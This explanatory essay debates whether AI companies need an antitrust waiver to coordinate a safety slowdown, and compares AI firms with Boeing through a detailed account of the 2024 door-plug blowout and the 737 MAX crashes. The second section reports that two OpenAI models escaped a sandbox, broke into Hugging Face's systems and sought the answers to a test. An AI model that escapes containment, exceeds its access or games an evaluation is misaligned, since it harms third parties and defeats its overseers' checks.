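# Boeing's Door Plug and AI Safety: Must AI Firms Coordinate to Make Safe Products?

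## The 2026 dispute over whether AI firms must act together to be safe

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and that they should slow down together. Because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product can break antitrust law, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the US government to let the companies discuss a slowdown without that risk. Critics from both the Trump and Biden administrations replied that a manufacturer owes the public a safe product whatever its rivals do.

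The reply compares AI firms to aircraft makers. In 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency-exit opening, blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. Boeing does not need help from Airbus, its main competitor, to keep the doors on its planes. On this view, Anthropic does not need help from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to keep its models from doing damage. How far the comparison holds depends partly on how much an AI model resembles an aircraft, and partly on what the companies would be agreeing to, because "coordination" can mean several different things.

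### From the petition to the essay

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". ("Frontier" is the industry's name for the most capable AI models.) According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. They were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their own successors and each generation may build the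 next one faster.

A security breach had just alarmed the industry. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running on them. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted government involved because a company that slows down alone may fall behind less cautious rivals. It therefore wants an outside body that can check whether a slowdown is really happening and bind every company at once.

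In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had always hoped to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies would compete on safety. He now thought this was not enough, and that developers had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on prevention could catch up. He warned that commercial incentives could make the risks worse through a "race to the bottom".

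Amodei's proposals ranged from steps Anthropic could take at once to steps that would need something like a treaty (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Frontier developers would agree on "common safety standards" and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from the US and other democratic governments. Amodei also hoped for deals with authoritarian governments. He thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Tests before release would be harder, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a limit on the overall pace of AI development hardest of all.

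The part about developers working together raised the antitrust question. The core of American antitrust law is the Sherman Act of 1890. *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Dina Kallay Delivers Virtual Remarks* (2025) describes the belief behind it, that "competition will produce not only lower prices, but also better goods and services". If two companies agree to make less of something, or to release it later, their customers lose the benefits of that competition. The law may punish such agreements even when the companies have a respectable reason. An antitrust waiver is government permission for talks or agreements that might otherwise be illegal. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for talks about safety, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

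Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, both welcomed the essay. But Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, which supports the critics' argument. He also acknowledged that monitoring a model and writing a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) "have significant costs", as Huamani and Chan quoted him, and that progress would be slower than it could be.

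### The replies

David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and then co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He was already objecting in August, when he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

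Sacks responded to the September essay by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He said the easiest way to avoid superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was for them to "agree not to build it" (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He also told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability.

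Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. Product liability is a maker's legal duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product. It is usually enforced through lawsuits after the harm occurs, but the prospect of paying gives the maker a reason to find the defect beforehand.

In an interview on September 14, Sacks said that a company has a basic obligation to make its own products safe, and that it should not offer to meet that obligation in exchange for relief from antitrust law or from liability. According to an account of the interview on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he also accepted limited transparency and auditing standards, so long as the auditors were truly independent. He did not share the companies' alarm. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their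 tech is safe* (2026). This is relevant to his position because someone who thinks the danger is modest will see less risk in leaving it to each company.

Sacks said he agreed with Lina Khan, who under President Biden chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer-protection law. Khan had written on September 13 that AI companies were liable for their models and could face civil or even criminal cases if they released unsafe technology. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) summarizes her position in its headline. She then argued in the title of an opinion article that officials had plenty of laws on the books and should use them (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, 2026).

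On October 4, Khan said it was odd to hear executives describe what were in effect "malfunctioning products", systems that repeatedly hacked other companies and governments, while presenting themselves as "somehow helpless". She said existing laws already apply, including those on product liability, consumer protection, tort (the law of civil wrongs), cybersecurity and public nuisance (ABC News, *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26*, 2026).

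But Khan did not think these laws were enough, and she wanted Congress to pass new ones, as it had for railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She had no faith in letting an industry write and enforce its own rules, and she dismissed the voluntary accord that AI executives had signed at the White House a few days earlier. Khan and Sacks therefore agreed about what the companies already owed the public, but not about how much the government should add to those obligations.

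Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman under President Trump, also objected to the waiver, but because it might shield the leading companies from competition (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Later in September, he made a point closer to Khan's, warning that the people behind a "rogue" AI system, not the tool, would have to answer for it (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*).

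### The argument inside the Boeing comparison

The comparison with Boeing's doors sums up these replies, and it is more useful to treat it as a form of argument than as one critic's remark. Aviation also came up in the debate in other ways, as when Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested to Huamani and Chan that people might judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether it runs on time and does not crash.

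Khan had also used Boeing as an example in a 2024 speech. According to *Lina Khan's Defective Critique of Boeing as "National Champion"* (2024), a critical response from the think tank ITIF, she argued that companies which governments treat as too important for antitrust enforcement behave badly because they lack competition. ITIF replied that Boeing had competed with Airbus for decades. In 2026, by contrast, Amodei argued that too much competition might make a manufacturer careless.

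Set out in steps, the argument from Boeing's doors runs as follows:

1. A maker controls whether its own product is safe.
2. The maker bears the cost when the product fails.
3. The methods for making the product safe are known.
4. Therefore the maker can produce a safe product, and has good reason to, without any agreement with its rivals.

Amodei accepts much of the first premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards developers install and how they test them, and that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully they train it. The Hugging Face breach also fits the premise, because OpenAI was running the test in its own sandbox and needed no competitor's consent to build a stronger one.

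Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argued for the second premise in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argued that liability works well before any verdict, because investors will not fund a product with a large enough legal risk, and a company that knows this will not build it. She said that liability had made cars safer, and that patients' lawsuits over missing warnings had forced drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. It is less certain whether courts will make AI developers pay on that scale.

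The third premise is the weakest. Aircraft makers know how to fasten a door, but nobody can yet guarantee the behavior of a highly capable AI model in the same way, and even measuring that behavior is hard. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, told Huamani and Chan that companies must keep investing in "scientifically valid" ways to test their models.

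A critic can give up this premise and still keep much of the conclusion. A company that does not know how to make a product safe can decline to build or sell it, and needs nobody's permission. This is unilateral restraint, a firm's decision to slow down or hold back without any promise from rivals. The companies' better answer, then, is that restraint by one of them would achieve too little. Their argument also has steps:

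1. When an AI model fails, much of the harm may fall on people who are neither its maker nor its customers.
2. Safety work takes time and money, so a company that does more of it than its rivals may lose customers and investors to them.
3. If the careful company falls behind, the public still faces the models of the less careful ones.
4. Therefore one company's restraint does little for the public unless its rivals hold back too.

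The harm in the first step is what economists call an externality, harm from a firm's activity that falls on people other than the firm and its customers. The usual example is factory smoke. Hugging Face was like the factory's neighbor, because it suffered a break-in caused by a test that another company was running. An airline that loses confidence in Boeing can buy from Airbus, but a bystander has no business to take elsewhere. Liability can make the company pay for such harm, to the extent that a court holds it responsible and it has the money.

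An AI model and an aircraft door differ most on the third step. A badly fitted door on an Airbus does not harm passengers in a Boeing, but if a rival's model attacks a hospital's computers, Anthropic's care with its own model does not help the hospital. The critics can answer that the rival made the model and should pay for the damage. That answer is fair where the law can be enforced against every developer, but it is weaker for developers in other countries, and competition with China was one of the main obstacles to a slowdown that Huamani and Chan described. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that a slowdown would require cooperation between companies and governments across countries, which she thought "highly unrealistic".

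Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may benefit if every company keeps its current place. This is a reason for caution about letting Anthropic set the pace, but it does not show that any of the argument's four steps is false.

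Even if all four steps hold, they do not by themselves justify an antitrust waiver, because a government rule would also restrain rivals without any agreement among the companies. The companies must also argue that no such rule will come in time. Some of their critics partly concede this. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" but proposed a structure for safety talks for use until Washington takes the lead.

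### Three things called coordination

Much of the disagreement narrows when the discussion turns to specific joint actions. Companies might follow common standards, which are technical or procedural requirements that apply to every firm in an industry, such as the same tests before any release. Sacks would accept some standards of this sort and Khan wants Congress to write stronger ones, so the dispute here is mostly about who should write them. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, complained in a written response to the essay, which Huamani and Chan quoted, that Amodei's plan would let a handful of powerful labs in one country set the rules for everyone. Some shared practices do not require a joint decision. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own, and Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same.

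Incident sharing means that firms tell one another, or a shared body, about failures and near misses. The July breach suggests why this could be valuable. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, and had already reported it to law enforcement. Few of the critics object to this kind of cooperation. Teachout wrote that companies can share safety information without colluding. Writing from the companies' perspective, the lawyer Evan Miller reached a compatible view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

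An output agreement is a deal between competitors to make less, release later or develop more slowly. This is what Sacks meant by a cartel, and it is the critics' main target. Chatbot subscribers alleged such an agreement when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, on the theory that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed to a slowdown by supporting one in public. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would allow much more than talking about safety.

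Neither side has kept these categories apart. Amodei asked for common standards and limits on the rate of progress in the same sentence, although a standard for testing models and a cap on how fast companies improve them raise very different concerns. Sacks told two competitors to "agree" not to build superintelligence, which, taken literally, would be an output agreement. He presumably meant that each company should decide for itself, but the companies' complaint is that acting alone hurts the company that does it and may not work.

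In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce therefore asked its contributors about output, specifically whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as something that needs special protection. At the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). If the government sets those limits for every developer, they are common standards, and companies can obey them without promises from one another.

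## The door plug that blew out of a Boeing 737 in 2024

On January 5, 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, for Ontario, California, with 177 people aboard. The airplane, a Boeing 737-9, had been in service for eight weeks. About six minutes after takeoff, as it climbed through 14,830 feet, a panel beside row 26 flew off and the air in the cabin rushed out. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries.

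The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States but cannot fine or regulate anyone. Its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), traces the accident to four missing bolts and a missing record. Because the engineering is simple, the case is a good test of the claim that a manufacturer can keep its product safe without help from its rivals.

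### How the plug came loose

The 737-9 has an opening for an emergency exit on each side behind the wing, but Alaska Airlines' seating layout did not require these exits, so plugs filled the openings. The plug on the left side measured about 29 by 59 inches and weighed 63 pounds. It had an ordinary window, so from inside the cabin it looked like the rest of the wall.

Twelve fittings along the plug's edges sit just inside twelve matching fittings on the frame, which stop the plug from moving straight outward. To open it, a mechanic has to lift the plug until the fittings clear one another and then tip the top outward on hinges at the bottom. Four bolts, two near the top and two near the bottom, keep the plug from lifting. Boeing's engineers later calculated that either lower bolt alone, or the two upper bolts together, would have held the plug. All four were missing, and nobody ever found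 them. According to Michigan Public (2025), investigators think someone probably threw them away.

The left plug stayed in place without its bolts for about 150 flights while vibration and flexing gradually worked it upward. The gap below it grew by only about half an inch, which a pilot walking around the airplane would probably not have noticed. Even after investigators removed the bolts from the plug on the other side of the same airplane, two people had to pull with an estimated force of more than 150 pounds to raise it. A pressurization warning light had come on during four earlier flights, two of them in the two days before the accident, but the NTSB attributed the warnings to a probable microchip fault and found nothing to connect them with the plug.

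When the plug blew out, the cockpit door burst open. Boeing had designed the door to open in a sudden loss of pressure but had not put this in the manuals, and the crew did not know. The noise made it very hard for the pilots and flight attendants to talk to one another. Two attendants saw the empty seats by the hole and believed passengers had gone through it, but the two people who had checked in for the nearest seats had reached the airport too late to board. A 15-year-old boy in the row ahead had his shirt torn off. The pilots put on oxygen masks, descended and landed back at Portland about 14 minutes after the plug separated.

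### Five rivets and a missing record

Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier in Wichita, Kansas, built the fuselage and delivered it to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with the plug correctly bolted in. On September 1, 2023, Boeing workers noticed five defective rivets in the frame beside the plug. One of Spirit's own suppliers had installed them, so Spirit's contract staff at Renton had to replace them. On September 6, a Spirit mechanic and a Spirit inspector recorded the job as done, but Boeing's inspectors found that the rivets had only a new coat of paint. Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused two airplanes. Spirit then argued that the damage was acceptable, but Boeing rejected that argument. The airplane kept moving down the production line during the dispute.

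Replacing the rivets meant opening the plug. Boeing's rules allowed only its door team to do that, and the work came up rarely. The team member who usually did it had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors, but he was on leave on September 18 and 19. Somebody opened the plug on the morning of September 18. A team lead on duty told investigators that he did not have the right tools and had never opened a door plug. An entry in the factory's tracking system that morning quoted the door manager as saying that a mechanic was opening the door, but the manager later said he did not remember asking for it.

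Somebody closed the plug early in the evening of September 19, when no member of the door team was at work. A photograph that Boeing workers texted each other at about 6:39 p.m. shows the plug shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions. A Boeing executive told reporters in June 2024 that the crew who move finished airplanes had closed it, but at a public hearing that August she agreed that the interviews did not identify anyone. The NTSB never established who opened or closed the plug.

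Boeing required workers to create a "removal record" whenever they disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. The record listed the steps for putting the part back and required signatures to confirm them, including a final one from a quality inspector. On September 17 a note in the tracking system had reminded staff to write one first. Nobody did, so no inspector checked the closed plug. The inspector who signed off the area on September 20 confirmed that the rivet paperwork was complete but did not look at the airplane. By then wall panels covered the empty bolt holes. Boeing delivered the airplane on October 31.

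### Where the NTSB placed the blame

In its probable cause, the NTSB blamed Boeing's "failure to provide adequate training, guidance, and oversight" to make sure that factory staff could follow the removal process. It did not cite the unidentified mechanics.

Boeing's managers had plenty of warning about weaknesses in the company's written instruction for removals. The instruction was more than 50 pages long and gave more exceptions than directions about when a record was necessary. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and one executive said that each attempt to clarify it had made it more complex. The instruction came up in 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023. Boeing disclosed nine of them, including one about a wing panel that came off in flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, raised the other seven. Employees also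 filed 35 internal reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024.

Boeing's workforce had also become less experienced. The company cut production after the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and it lost experienced workers during the pandemic. When it resumed hiring in 2022, many recruits had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 program estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to between 25% and 30% in a decade. New door workers learned by watching colleagues, and Boeing kept no list of the tasks they had to master. It did not formally assess the risks of a less experienced workforce.

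Boeing had a voluntary safety management system, a company-wide method for finding and controlling hazards. But none of the 15 factory employees and contractors who discussed it with investigators could explain what it was. Boeing had begun a risk review of removals in June 2023, three months before somebody opened the plug, and was still working on it when the accident happened.

The investigation reflects better on Spirit than on Boeing. The defective rivets made it necessary to open the plug, and Spirit's inaccurate record delayed the repair, but its staff had no authority to remove or replace the bolts. The NTSB did not include Spirit in the probable cause. Still, Spirit's quality control was not good. It had started an improvement plan in 2023 after sending Boeing fuselages with undetected defects, and the FAA had alleged 27 violations of quality procedures in audits of its plants over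 the previous year.

The FAA's "ineffective" surveillance was a contributing cause. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which mentioned the removal instruction. Yet FAA staff knew that the instruction had a history of problems, and the agency had accepted each of Boeing's attempts to fix it. The FAA's audit-planning tools did not reliably detect recurring faults, and the agency normally destroyed enforcement records after five years. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the board's public meeting that the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

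The NTSB planned to survey Boeing's safety culture, but dropped the survey because, after a seven-week strike in late 2024, the results would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023. It therefore could not determine whether pressure to produce airplanes had played a part in the accident. Several of the workers it interviewed mentioned such pressure, though most did not think it excessive. The case is weak evidence either way on whether competition with Airbus made Boeing careless.

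### The grounding, the production cap and the fine

Alaska grounded its 737-9s immediately. On January 6 the FAA grounded all airplanes of that type until their operators had inspected the plugs. The order affected 171 aircraft. Airlines finished all but four of the inspections by January 31, and every plug they inspected had its bolts. As far as anyone knows, only one airplane was missing them, although the weak removal process behind the error affected the whole factory.

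The FAA also capped 737 MAX production at 38 airplanes a month. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) described the cap as unprecedented. An FAA audit of the 737 line found compliance problems in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing process and how it handled and stored parts. The agency set out to hire more than 15 additional inspectors, required Boeing to produce a comprehensive improvement plan, and had senior officials meet with the company every week to review its progress.

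Boeing changed a good deal under this supervision:

- New door workers must now perform each task ten times under supervision.
- Only staff with extra training can start a removal record.
- An airplane with important work unfinished cannot move to the next position on the line unless Boeing first assesses the risk and plans for it.
- Boeing and Spirit redesigned the plug, adding two retaining devices that block the wall panels from going on until they are engaged. The bolts will hang from cords when a mechanic takes them out, so that anyone can see they are not in place. In May 2025 Boeing expected to fit the new design to new airplanes sometime in 2026, once it was certified.

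The direct penalty was small. In September 2025 the FAA proposed civil fines of about $3.1 million for violations, some of them related to the door plug. Boeing had already paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million in initial compensation for the grounding. The production cap mattered more to Boeing's business, because the company had been building about 52 of these airplanes a month before 2018 and had a long queue of orders.

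The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025 and, according to Catchpole and Shepardson, to 47 in May 2026. By September, Boeing was having trouble reaching a steady 47 because wing production had fallen behind (Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*), so the FAA's limit was no longer the only constraint on production. In October, the FAA cleared the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the airplane, for airline service (OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines*, 2026). Boeing's chief executive wants to reach 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

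Boeing still needs the FAA's agreement to build airplanes faster. In late November, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that the FAA had added a new 737 line in Everett, Washington, to Boeing's production certificate, the regulator's approval of a factory's system for building aircraft. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver airplanes from that line or increase its output.

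### What the case does to the argument

The critics of the AI companies are right on the main point about Boeing. The mistake happened in Boeing's own factory, where its quality rules also governed Spirit's staff, so Boeing could reject the rivet work. Airbus had no part in the error or the repair. The NTSB made 19 new recommendations to Boeing and the FAA, none of which involves an agreement between Boeing and a competitor.

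The premise that safe methods are known needs more care, because a company can know exactly what a safe product looks like and still fail to make one. Boeing knew that the plug needed bolts. Its records since 2018 contain 62 instances in which staff opened or removed one of these plugs and documented the work properly, though a search of records cannot find the occasions when nobody wrote anything down. But Boeing lacked an organization that could do a simple, familiar task correctly every time, including on a day when the one expert was away. Michael Graham, a member of the NTSB, doubted that Boeing's systems at the time would have caught errors of this type even if workers had documented the removal.

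Liability did not close that gap. In September 2023 Boeing had as strong a financial reason to build safe airplanes as any manufacturer could have, since two crashes had already led to a long grounding of the 737 MAX. Yet it still left a defective procedure in use after a decade of warnings. This is evidence against David Sacks's view that product liability and market pressure provide enough discipline. One failure cannot show that they achieve nothing, however, because the accidents that liability prevents are never investigated. The case is weaker evidence against Lina Khan's view, since she also wants new legislation.

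Part of the remedy came from a regulator, the FAA, whose measures included a limit on Boeing's output. Airbus remained free to sell as many aircraft as it could. If the two companies had agreed to build fewer airplanes, that would have been an output agreement, and very likely illegal. Limiting Boeing alone made sense because the fault was in its factory, and slower production there gave it time to correct its work whatever Airbus did. Only one of the changes, a rule the FAA issued in April 2024, also binds other manufacturers. It requires companies that build aircraft to run a safety management system, and Congress had ordered it before the accident.

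Regulation had failed here as well, however. The FAA often inspected the Renton factory throughout the years when removals were going wrong. After the accident, it required Boeing to show that it could build airplanes properly before it could build more of them, which gave Boeing a reason to fix its procedures that the earlier audits had not.

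## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the rivalry with Airbus

The door plug investigation could not settle whether competition with Airbus had made Boeing careless. There is better evidence about the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, because Congress obtained internal records from the years when Boeing was designing the airplane. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it in harsh language, but it quotes Boeing's emails and meeting notes for many of its main findings.

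### Why Boeing updated an old airplane

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial airplane business, told employees that he did not expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737. He thought the company would probably design a new small airplane for the end of the decade instead.

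That spring, according to press reports the committee cites, the chief executive of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus airplanes. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. Boeing changed its plan. In July American ordered 260 A320-family airplanes but also pledged to buy 100 updated 737s. In August Boeing announced the new model, with commitments for 496 from five airlines. One analyst estimated that new engines for the 737 would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with about $10 billion for a new airplane. Boeing also believed it did not have time to design a new one.

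### How the wish to avoid training shaped MCAS

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground, so the larger engines did not fit in the old position. Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, a control surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

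Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have taken time and cost airlines money. The program's chief engineer called this a "design objective". In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required simulator training. Across all of Southwest's orders and options, the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

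This goal influenced the design and what Boeing told regulators. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for an additional, computed airspeed indicator, partly because it might have led to simulator training. That June, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, emphasizing it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours.

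Boeing also made MCAS more powerful late in the program. On March 30, 2016, its managers approved a redesign that let the software move the stabilizer farther at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. The chief engineer, who had approved the redesign, later told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

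### Two crashes

The failure followed the same course in both accidents:

1. The airplane had two sensors measuring the angle of the nose to the air, but MCAS used only one of them.
2. That sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.
3. MCAS pushed the nose down.
4. The pilots brought the nose back up, but the false reading continued, so MCAS pushed it down again.
5. The pilots lost control while struggling against these repeated movements.

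The day before the first crash, a mechanic at the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of one of its MAXs. MCAS activated on the next flight, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. On October 29, 2018, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same airplane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the airplane crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

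On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began to give false readings after a normal takeoff. MCAS activated four times. The airplane crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people aboard.

There were other errors, particularly in the first accident. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the Florida repair shop that had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor. Investigators also found that photographs the mechanic supplied as proof of his work showed a different airplane. But sensors sometimes fail, and a safe design has to allow for that.

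The FAA had a chance to prevent the second crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, it grounded them on March 13, 2019, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### What Boeing withheld

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. It approved the MAX by amending the 737's original 1967 certificate. Under delegated certification, the manufacturer's employees check much of the design on the regulator's behalf. Boeing called these employees authorized representatives.

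Some authorized representatives knew about serious problems and did not tell the FAA. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least six internal Boeing documents mentioned the finding between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design, and a failure of this kind occurred in both crashes.

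Boeing also delivered about 200 airplanes before the first crash without saying that, on most of them, the light meant to warn that the two sensors disagreed did not work. Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. Boeing had no legal duty to report the simulator result, but the light was part of the approved design, so it had to work on every airplane.

The FAA made concealment easier by delegating so much of the certification work to Boeing. It originally delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX, but by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In a survey Boeing conducted that year, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they had faced "undue pressure".

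Even when the FAA's specialists did object, their managers sometimes overruled them. Between the two crashes, for example, Boeing asked to remove the copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning. It had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing refused because of the risk of a fuel tank igniting, but FAA management reversed the decision a week later.

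Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee concluded that the regulations themselves needed repair.

### The 2020 law and the criminal case

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Its main changes were:

- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information about a design, including information about systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command.
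- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates decisions on critical new features.
- The FAA approves the individual employees who do delegated work at makers of large airliners, and supervisors who interfere with them can be fined.
- Manufacturers must run safety management systems, a requirement the FAA put into effect with its 2024 rule.

The act also required large airliners certified after December 2022 to have modern crew-alerting systems, which help pilots prioritize warnings. The FAA had excused Boeing from fitting one to the MAX, partly because of the expense. When the deadline arrived, Congress exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

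The criminal case was about deception and did not directly address the decision to rely on one sensor. As the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts, the Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a case while the company meets certain conditions. In 2022, a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, the only individual prosecutors charged.

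In May 2024, four months after the door plug blew out, the Department of Justice said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. A new deal would have required Boeing to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve it, Fortune (2025) reported. According to the department, it then signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing on May 29, 2025. Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation, and safety and quality measures. Fortune noted that Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant, when it might otherwise have had an independent monitor.

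O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. He found the objections of the victims' families compelling, but concluded that he could not block the dismissal just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The families appealed, and in March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against them. It held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because the agreement no longer bound anyone. It also held that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that in 2023 the same court had called the challenge premature.

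The court refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). By September, a $444.5 million fund was about to begin paying the victims' estates, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026).

### Too little competition or too much?

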